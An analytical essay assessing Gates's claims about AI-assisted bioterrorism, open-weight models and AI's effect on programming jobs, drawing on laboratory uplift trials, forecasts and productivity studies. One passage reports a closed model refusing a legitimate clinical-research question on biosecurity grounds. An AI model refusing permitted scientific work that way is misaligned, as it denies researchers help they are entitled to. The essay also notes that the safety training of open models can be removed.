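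Suppose, for illustration, that a determined group has a 20% chance of managing each of four steps (design, materials, production and release). Its chance of managing all four is 0.16% (20% × 20% × 20% × 20%). If AI made the design step certain, the overall chance would be five times as high but still only 0.8%. If AI instead raised the chance at every step from 20% to 30%, the overall chance would also be about 0.8%.

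So a little help with every step can matter as much as a lot of help with one. The true odds of success could be higher than you get by multiplying the odds of each step, because groups can try again after a failure, and a group that is competent at one step is probably competent at the next.

Forecasters seem to have made some allowance for the other steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold gain.

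### Experiments with beginners

Researchers call AI's contribution "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. In practice the comparison is nearly always with the internet.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. Everyone had two tries at a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first try, three people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one person without it.

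With groups this small, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide in AI's favour about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The results for the second try are inconsistent, because the paper gives the internet group's total as three successes but describes only two. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its success counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The version in the final study was better, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

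*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger trial, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading chat models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks. Together, the tasks imitated the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

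The staff trained participants only in safety. Participants had to find out for themselves how to do each task and which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The chat models ran without the filters that companies normally use to catch dangerous biology questions, so the trial tested something close to an unrestricted model.

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group, a result that surprised most experts. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely)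 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the experiment because so few people had finished the core tasks.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on tasks done entirely on a computer. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, ran the study with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered hard biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, did longer computing tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

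Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the novices "4.16 times" more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is between three and four times as high.

| Study | Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Finished on first try | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
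| Hong and colleagues | Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer tasks | Over 17% | About 5% |

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. AI made no clear difference on only one test. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that test, so there was much less left to find with AI.

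The Active Site result is only partly reassuring. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out that AI doubled them. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

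### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin the sauce because they can't tell from the recipe what "thick enough" looks like. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chat model, which makes sense if they needed to see the techniques performed.

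The participants also used AI badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though that is often the quickest way to ask what has gone wrong. Experts write most biology tests for AI in technical language and can tell when a reply is nonsense, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or when to doubt the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the chat models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Bean and colleagues found the same thing when British adults used chat models for medical questions.

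Yet practice didn't obviously solve the problem. People in the Active Site trial who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the group with access to AI came to think AI was helping them less.

They may have been right. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a study for SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. One task began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people went into their last attempt with choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

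Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, which isn't bad for beginners, and it suggests that manual skill was less of an obstacle than the overall result of 12 out of 56 implies. The 41% is an upper estimate of the whole group's manual skill, since some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Even among those who chose correctly, 17 failed.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, think the idea of a tacit knowledge "barrier" is too crude. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic handling takes days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a long procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Working out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the easiest routes to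 harm need only the basic skills, which thousands of high-school and university students learn every year.

The Active Site trial offers some support to both sides. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a well-stocked laboratory and didn't have to work in secret.

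### The record of failed programmes

Sceptics who stress tacit knowledge can point to past attempts to make biological weapons. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that states and terrorists have repeatedly found these weapons much harder to make than outsiders assumed. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on them, yet staff at one site could need years to reproduce work that colleagues elsewhere had already done and written down.

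She argues that teams hold the knowledge as much as individuals do, and that secret programmes are bad for teams because people can't talk freely, compare notes or admit mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had ample money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It attempted several biological attacks in the 1990s but apparently harmed nobody with them. It did kill people with chemicals, including in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

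A chatbot can't stop the cult's members from quarrelling or make a paranoid leader listen to bad news, but it could replace some of the colleagues whom a secret group can't consult. It is available at all hours, and using it on the group's own computer wouldn't alert the police. A knowledgeable adviser would probably have caught some of the mistakes that wasted earlier groups' time.

The historical record is also thin. Very few groups are known to have tried seriously, so their failures are weak evidence of what would happen if many more did. Governments wanted weapons that an army could store and aim, which is a different and often harder task than a terrorist's. One attack suggests that a large team isn't necessary. The FBI concluded that a government scientist acting alone sent the letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he had years of training.

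History therefore gives good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn an ordinary person into a bioweapons maker, but it is less reassuring about someone who already has most of the skills. No trial has yet established how much AI helps experts in the lab. In reflections published by METR (2026), a co-author of the Active Site trial calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

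### What may have changed since mid-2025

Companies released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, so it was already becoming outdated by the time it ended. In its post, METR calls for similar trials about every six months. Researchers have apparently not published a repeat with 2026 models, even though the first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for an AI company.

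Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift. That seems likely, because the old models' errors led the AI group to waste many attempts, but it isn't certain, because beginners would still have to carry out the better advice correctly.

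OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help people with basic training to create a known threat. The company can apply the rating as a precaution, so it does not show that anyone has created such a threat with a model's help.

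The results were more comforting for new threats. OpenAI invited two leading experts on pandemics to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The experts deliberately asked simple, open-ended questions, as a person without specialised knowledge might. An expert who knew what to ask for could get more out of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the same model as highly capable in biology, but not a distinct jump over earlier models.

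Current models still seem to fall short of the judgement that takes people years to acquire. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratories working on drugs and genetics, giving them the records that existed at the time and asking what to do next. The best two agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Some of the answers the researchers marked wrong may have been reasonable, because they graded against what the laboratory had decided. But the agents did better after a one-sentence hint, so they often knew the relevant facts and failed to see which ones mattered.

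Ordinary tests are also likely to overstate AI's ability here. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, while many existing tests use charts that scientists chose for publication.

OpenAI also commissioned a test of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could run by itself, in simulation and with harmless organisms. Turner quotes the company's admission that it doesn't yet know what result would be worrying. If robots could do the bench work reliably, beginners' lack of manual skill would matter much less. But a group would then need access to an advanced automated laboratory, and its owners might ask about the work.

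### Why nobody can recall an open model

Everything so far applies to AI models in general, but Gates singles out open ones because their developers have less control over them. Anthropic can block a dangerous request to Claude, look for a pattern across many conversations, and tighten its filters the next day. It stopped the five cases in Gounder's article because it could see them.

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can undo that training without the developer knowing. If researchers discover a year later that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer can remove it from its website but can't delete the copies people already have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that regulators can't supervise what people do with a model in private either.

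Whether a release can be reversed affects how much testing a developer should do beforehand. METR's co-author thinks companies could reasonably release a closed model before finishing a long trial if misuse is unlikely in the meantime, because they can still strengthen the safeguards. That reasoning doesn't apply to an open model, because nobody can reverse its release.

Closed models have also given people a lot of help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used the companies' ordinary products, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so a group in 2025 would have had little reason to prefer an open model. Companies have since tightened their controls, which makes open models more attractive to anyone they turn away. OpenAI corrected a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio had reported before releasing the model to the public. The developer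 of an open model could also make such a correction before release, but not afterward.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the frontier on average. That figure describes general ability, and a model could be further behind in biology, or not behind at all. Axios considers frontier models much more likely to produce something new. But even if open models lagged by a year, anyone could now download one roughly as capable as those in the Active Site trial. Safeguards on closed frontier models mostly delay misuse, and the delay helps only if people use it to work on vaccines, detection and screening.

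Developers do have one safeguard that stays in place after a model is released, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models performed much worse on the risky parts of biology but as well on other things. The gap persisted through a good deal of further training meant to close it, whereas ordinary refusals tend to be easy to remove.

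Filtering training data is the most promising idea in this area, but the researchers warned that it isn't enough on its own. Their models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and a far more capable model might work out some of the information that was filtered out. A filter also removes only material that someone has recognised as dangerous, and it doesn't affect models that are already public.

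### Models that design biology

Chat models give explanations and advice in ordinary language, while biological design models are closer to scientific instruments. For example, a researcher describes a protein that should stick to a particular target, and the model returns candidate sequences. A beginner would have struggled to use most of these models, because they require knowledge of both biology and programming, and a layman can't interpret the output.

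AI models can produce designs in quantities no person could match. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, reports that a drug-discovery model once generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were designs for chemicals, not germs, and the researchers never made them. The number is frightening, but it measures only the design step, which was already the quickest. The same article reports that quite a few scientists think current precautions are adequate.

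Many design models are open, often because academics built them and publish their work. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that some developers withhold part of the method or data to protect their business or prevent misuse. The institute and SecureBio have built a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate such a tool from limited public information. If agents can, keeping a tool closed will protect it for less time than its developers expect.

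General AI agents are also making the tools easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some design work by themselves, which opens it to people who couldn't have used the software, and that experts can use agents to try far more designs than before. Experts seem the more serious concern because they may be able to make, test and improve a design, while a beginner with a clever design still can't make it.

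This reading also makes Gates's choice of words defensible. If "design" refers to a skilled group with specialised tools, then the Active Site trial, which gave chatbots to undergraduates, is barely evidence against his claim. It is evidence against a different fear, that chatbots will let almost anyone make a biological weapon. There is little direct evidence for or against the claim about skilled groups, because nobody has run an equivalent trial with them.

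### What openness is good for

Closed models refuse many legitimate scientific questions. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports putting a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis to two Claude models and four leading open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all the open models answered, and an expert colleague gave the best two open answers 85% and Opus 5 75%. One of those two open answers cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5. This was one question graded by one person, but scientists who work on infectious disease will recognise the problem. They are the most likely to set off the filters, even though the world needs them to find the next outbreak early.

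Poor countries have other reasons to want open models. A health ministry can run an open model on its own machines, keep patients' data at home and adapt the model to a language that no American company supports. It also doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will raise the price or withdraw the service. The Gates Foundation wants AI to work in these places, so a general ban on open models would damage the programmes Gates is paying for. Independent researchers need open models too. O'Brien and Casper could hardly have tested their filters without being free to inspect and modify models.

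One reply is that companies can give vetted scientists less restricted access to closed models. That works well for a professor at a famous university, but a laboratory in a small country may wait a long time for approval if it has no connections at the company and the company doesn't recognize its institution.

A better reply is that a model trained without the most dangerous parts of virology could still serve nearly all the purposes Gates hopes for, and developers could release it openly at much less risk. A nurse deciding whether a feverish child needs hospital care, a farmer with yellow maize and a pupil stuck on an equation don't need that material. The drawback is that biologists would still have to ask somebody's permission to use a model that includes it.

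## Whether AI-assisted bioterrorism is a greater risk than a natural pandemic

In the letter, Gates calls bioterrorism with open AI models "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic. He gives no figures and doesn't say in what sense the risk is greater. He could mean that an attack is more likely, that it would kill more people, that it would cause more deaths on average when both likelihood and size are counted, or that the danger is growing faster.

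Published estimates suggest that Gates is wrong to rank AI-assisted bioterrorism above a natural pandemic on likelihood or average deaths. They partly support him on the very worst outcomes, and more strongly on growth in the risk. But every figure for attacks is a judgement, since no terrorist group is known to have killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon.

### Which is more likely

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, provides the most detailed figures for natural outbreaks. They modelled how influenza and new coronaviruses jump from animals to people and spread around the world, then simulated the coming year 100,000 times. They estimated a 6.8% chance that an epidemic killing more than 80,000 people would begin in a given year, a 4.2% chance of one killing at least 10 million, and a 0.6% chance of one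 killing at least 100 million. The researchers consider these estimates a lower bound because the model omits several kinds of natural disease.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues instead studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and adjusted for how often new outbreaks have occurred since 2000. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as Covid would occur about once every 59 years, a 1.7% chance each year. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a Covid-sized death toll at 2% to 3%, a similar figure despite the different methods. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that published an earlier version of their work, describes this as a coin flip over 25 years.

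Gates's own estimate is similar. In January 2025 he put the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at 10% to 15% (Dyos 2025, *Bill Gates says the odds of another pandemic*), which works out at roughly 2.6% to 4% a year.

Researchers have to ask people for forecasts to estimate the risk of human-caused epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. When the experts were asked to assume that AI had reached certain capabilities, the median rose to as much as 1.5%.

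A natural epidemic with about the same death toll is 23 times as likely as a human-caused one if the chance of the human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, and 4.5 times as likely if that chance is 1.5%.

One of the capabilities behind the 1.5% figure was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second of these capabilities, strong performance on long questions about biological threats. The survey also asked about AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, but the Active Site trial gave no sign that the models of mid-2025 could do anything like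 that.

If the experts meant what they said, their forecast should now be 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 other forecasters a similar question later in 2025, after o3's result was public, their median was still 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the figure if anything. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that chat models had given Active Site's beginners no clear advantage. Forecasters apparently worry less about an actual high score on a virology test than the first group predicted.

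In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Even if the chance were 1%, a natural epidemic of this size would be nearly seven times as likely.

"Human-caused" is also broader than what Gates describes, since the later survey counted accidental leaks from laboratories. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked separately about attacks by terrorists and by governments, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the results. The median superforecaster expected 0.038 attacks by non-government groups that killed over 100,000 people by 2050, or about 0.14% a year, and four times as many by governments. The median biological-risk expert expected no attacks of either kind.

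*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers individuals and very small groups, which is closer to Gates's worry but leaves out a large, rich cult. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try and the chance that they would succeed. He estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Righetti also worked on the 2025 survey and used forecasting data as evidence, so his estimates don't independently confirm the survey's similar numbers.

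Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland report a much higher figure in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 272 AI experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance that these would cause a catastrophe within five years, or 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

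Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or equally grave damage to something like democracy. Their category also includes computer viruses, autonomous weapons and nuclear arms, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe. Even so, the 21% estimate is below the 28% chance that Madhav and colleagues give for a natural epidemic killing at least a million people in five years.

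### Which would kill more people on average

A rarer event can be the greater risk if it kills enough people. Expected deaths are the yearly chance of an event multiplied by the average number of people it kills. If a large natural epidemic has a 6.8% chance and a human-caused one has a 0.3% chance, the human-caused one must kill about 23 times as many people (6.8 ÷ 0.3) to match it. At 1.5% it must kill 4.5 times as many, and at 0.2%, 34 times as many.

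Madhav and colleagues estimate that natural respiratory epidemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average, nearly all of them in the largest events. Dividing 2.5 million by the 6.8% yearly chance of a large epidemic gives about 37 million deaths per large epidemic. That average is higher than Covid's toll of perhaps 11 or 12 million direct deaths in its first two years because a few simulated pandemics are much worse. To cause as many expected deaths, a human-caused epidemic would have to kill about 830 million people if its yearly chance were 0.3%, or about 170 million if it were 1.5%.

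The estimate of deaths from natural pandemics could be too high. In the 2023 version of the paper, Madhav and colleagues say that some of the data and code are commercial property, so outsiders can't check everything. Most of the team worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a biosecurity business. Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated 720,000 expected deaths a year in *Pandemic risk: how large are the expected losses?* (2017), though they counted only influenza. With their figure, a human-caused epidemic would have to kill 240 million people to match the natural risk if its annual probability were 0.3%, or 48 million if it were 1.5%.

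| Source of risk | Expected deaths a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Natural respiratory epidemics (Madhav and colleagues) | 2.5 million | None given |
| Natural influenza pandemics (Fan and colleagues) | 720,000 | None given |
| Lone attackers, baseline (Righetti) | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Lone attackers, if AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Lone attackers, if AI also helps find new viruses | 50,000 | 3,000 to 984,000 |

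Righetti's highest figure exceeds the lower estimate for natural pandemics but not the higher one. He assumes that an attack that grows into an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. So he gives little weight to an attack on the scale of the 1918 influenza, whereas Madhav and colleagues' average depends mostly on natural pandemics at least that large.

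Allowing for much worse attacks would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If the yearly chance of an attack that causes an epidemic is 1%, and one such attack in a hundred kills a billion people, that adds 100,000 expected deaths a year (1% × 1% × 1 billion). One such attack in four would have to kill a billion people to match the 2.5 million deaths a year from natural epidemics.

### Which could be worse at its worst

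Gates may have meant that the worst attack would be deadlier than the worst natural pandemic. Axios reports that when it privately asks AI leaders which AI risk worries them most, almost all name a killer pathogen, though it adds that this "isn't a likely scenario".

One plausible reason to fear attacks more than natural pandemics is that a person could choose or alter a virus to kill people, whereas evolution doesn't favour viruses for killing. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought it would be easier to create dangerous pathogens than to defend against them. Others doubted that many people would want a weapon they couldn't aim, especially when guns and explosives are easier to get.

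The same people forecast the risks from natural and genetically engineered pathogens in that tournament, so their answers are easier to compare than figures from separate studies. The table gives Williams's median forecasts of the chance of each outcome by 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters, natural | Superforecasters, engineered | Experts, natural | Experts, engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% of people die | 3.63% | 4% | 8.14% | 10.25% |
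| At least 10% die | 1% | 0.8% | 0.85% | 3% |
| Human extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts and the superforecasters both considered the two dangers about equally likely to kill 1% of humanity, or roughly 80 million people. Both groups thought an engineered pathogen was more likely than a natural one to cause human extinction: 100 times as likely according to the experts, and about five times according to the superforecasters.

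This is the best evidence for Gates's ranking, but it is weak. The last two rows come from the final survey, which only seven biological-risk experts answered. The organisers recruited partly through groups that study human extinction, whose members probably worry about it more than most biologists do. The engineered pathogens could come from governments or laboratory accidents as well as terrorists. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, so the answers are of little use for judging how much today's AI adds to the risk.

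The table also conflicts with Madhav and colleagues' model. They give a 0.8% yearly chance of a natural epidemic that kills over 1% of humanity, or nearly one in two by 2100 if the rate stayed the same, compared with the tournament's medians of 4% and 8%. Most teams started from historical rates of 0.1% to 0.5% a year, and the low medians suggest that they then lowered these because medicine has improved. The model already allows for vaccines and other countermeasures, so it isn't obvious who is right. Natural and engineered pathogens are about equally dangerous at this scale if the forecasters are right, but natural ones are far more dangerous if the model is. The ranking therefore depends on estimates of the risk from influenza as well as from terrorists.

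### Which is growing faster

The risk of a natural pandemic is probably rising as people clear forests, keep more livestock and travel more. Marani and colleagues calculate that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could triple in the coming decades. A pandemic as intense as that of 1918 would then occur about once every 127 years, compared with once every 400 years today.

The forecasts imply that the risk of a human-caused epidemic starts much lower but grows faster. The experts' estimate rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, when they assumed more capable AI, and Righetti's estimate for lone attackers rises about sevenfold. Either increase could happen within years, because it depends on how quickly AI improves and spreads.

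But these are predictions of what would happen if AI passed certain thresholds, and nobody has observed a rise. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, described studies in this area as early-stage and often speculative. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey said they would raise their median estimate to 1.3% if half the beginners with AI completed the core tasks in a repeat of the Active Site trial, but they expected only 7% to do so in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory in 2025 but badly underestimated how soon it would match virologists on a test, so their predictions could be wrong in either direction.

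The best-supported reading of Gates's claim is that the risk of bioterrorism is growing, but he wrote that it is a greater risk than a natural pandemic "today". He could have defended a warning that it may become the greater risk if AI keeps improving and nobody strengthens the safeguards.

A smaller risk can still deserve urgent attention if it is easier to reduce. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. No comparable set of rules would stop viruses from jumping from animals to people. But the experts assumed that the most capable models would stay closed, so the lower estimate is less reassuring about the open models that worry Gates.

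## What AI does to the demand for workers

In the letter, which Pringle reprinted, Gates says AI is already affecting the job market and that its effect will grow over the next five years. His reasoning implies that demand for workers could fall or rise. Firms will need fewer people for the same output, but the output will also be cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and firms may then need more people. Gates calls the effects "hard to model" and doesn't say which he expects to be larger.

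### When cheaper output creates jobs

In a simple model, a web designer who builds ten websites a year can build twenty with AI. Output per worker rises by a factor of A, which here is 2. If wages are the firm's only cost and competition makes it pass the whole saving on to customers, the price of a website halves. In general, the price falls to 1/A of what it was.

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, customers buy A^e times as many websites as before. Each designer builds A times as many as before, so the number of designers is multiplied by A^e ÷ A, or A^(e−1).

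With A = 2 and e = 1, customers buy twice as many websites and employment stays the same. If e is 0.5, they buy only 41% more and employment falls by 29%. If e is 1.5, they buy nearly three times as many and employment rises by 41%. Employment in this model is proportional to customers' total spending, because all the money goes to designers whose pay hasn't changed. So the number of programming jobs depends on whether people spend more on software in total when each piece costs less.

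Gates's example of computing suggests that they might, although people also bought more computers because they were richer and because inventors kept finding new uses for them.

The result changes a lot if wages aren't the only cost. A software firm also pays for offices, servers, advertising and now AI. If wages are 60% of its costs, doubling output per worker cuts the price by only 30%, which gives customers less reason to buy more. The table shows the change in employment in this case and two others.

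| Elasticity | Output per worker doubles, wages are the only cost | Output per worker doubles, wages are 60% of costs | Output per worker rises 18%, wages are the only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −40% | −8% |
| 1 | No change | −29% | No change |
| 1.5 | +41% | −15% | +8% |

When wages are 60% of costs, employment falls even at an elasticity of 1.5, and it would take an elasticity of nearly 2 to prevent the fall. The effect would be similar if firms kept part of the saving as profit.

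Elasticity can also change as a product gets cheaper. The economist James Bessen found that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because most people had owned few clothes and bought many more once cloth was cheap. Later, when people had plenty of clothes, better machines reduced the number of jobs. A formula with a fixed e misses this turning point. With e at 1.5, it implies that making programmers 100 times as productive would multiply the number of programming jobs by ten, which is hard to believe.

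The model also covers only one industry. People who save money on software can spend it in restaurants, and Gates makes this point when he says AI will increase demand in other areas by making the world richer. Total employment could therefore hold steady while programming jobs decline, but that wouldn't help a 55-year-old programmer who can't live on a waiter's pay.

### Speeding up part of a job

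AI rarely speeds up everything a worker does. A programmer might spend 30% of her time writing code and the rest planning, testing, reviewing colleagues' work and sitting in meetings. If AI doubles the speed at which she writes code, a project that took 100 hours now takes 85. Her output per hour rises by about 18% (100 ÷ 85), the figure in the last column of the table. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, her output per hour would rise by only 43% (100 ÷ 70).

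Technology blogger Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of software work. At those shares, doubling coding speed would raise total output by 14% to 21%.

AI would have to help with most of her job to make her twice as productive overall. If it helped with 80% of her work, she would have to do that part about 2.7 times as fast. That is more plausible now than in 2023, when AI tools mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. Today's coding agents can also plan a change, run the tests and fix what fails. But someone still has to decide what the software should do and whether it is safe to release.

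### Whether AI makes programmers twice as efficient

Gates says that AI makes software developers "at least twice as efficient", and one early experiment supports him. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, needed 55.8% less time than those without it, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast. But this was a small, standard task started from scratch, and three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

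By contrast, AI slowed experienced programmers down in a trial of their ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised controlled trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who worked on large, mature projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

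That trial tested tools that are now long out of date. But it also showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which is still a reason to be cautious about any claim based on their impressions.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed the developers slightly. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of the research, treats the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, although it had moved from a slowdown to a speedup.

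The studies report their results in different ways, so the table converts them all to speed, with 1 meaning that AI made no difference.

| Study | Work tested | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | One small set task | 2.26 |
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Developers' own projects | 0.84 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Developers' own projects | 1.22 |
| METR's second trial, new recruits | Developers' own projects | 1.04 |

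The second trial probably understates AI's benefits. According to METR (2026), some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

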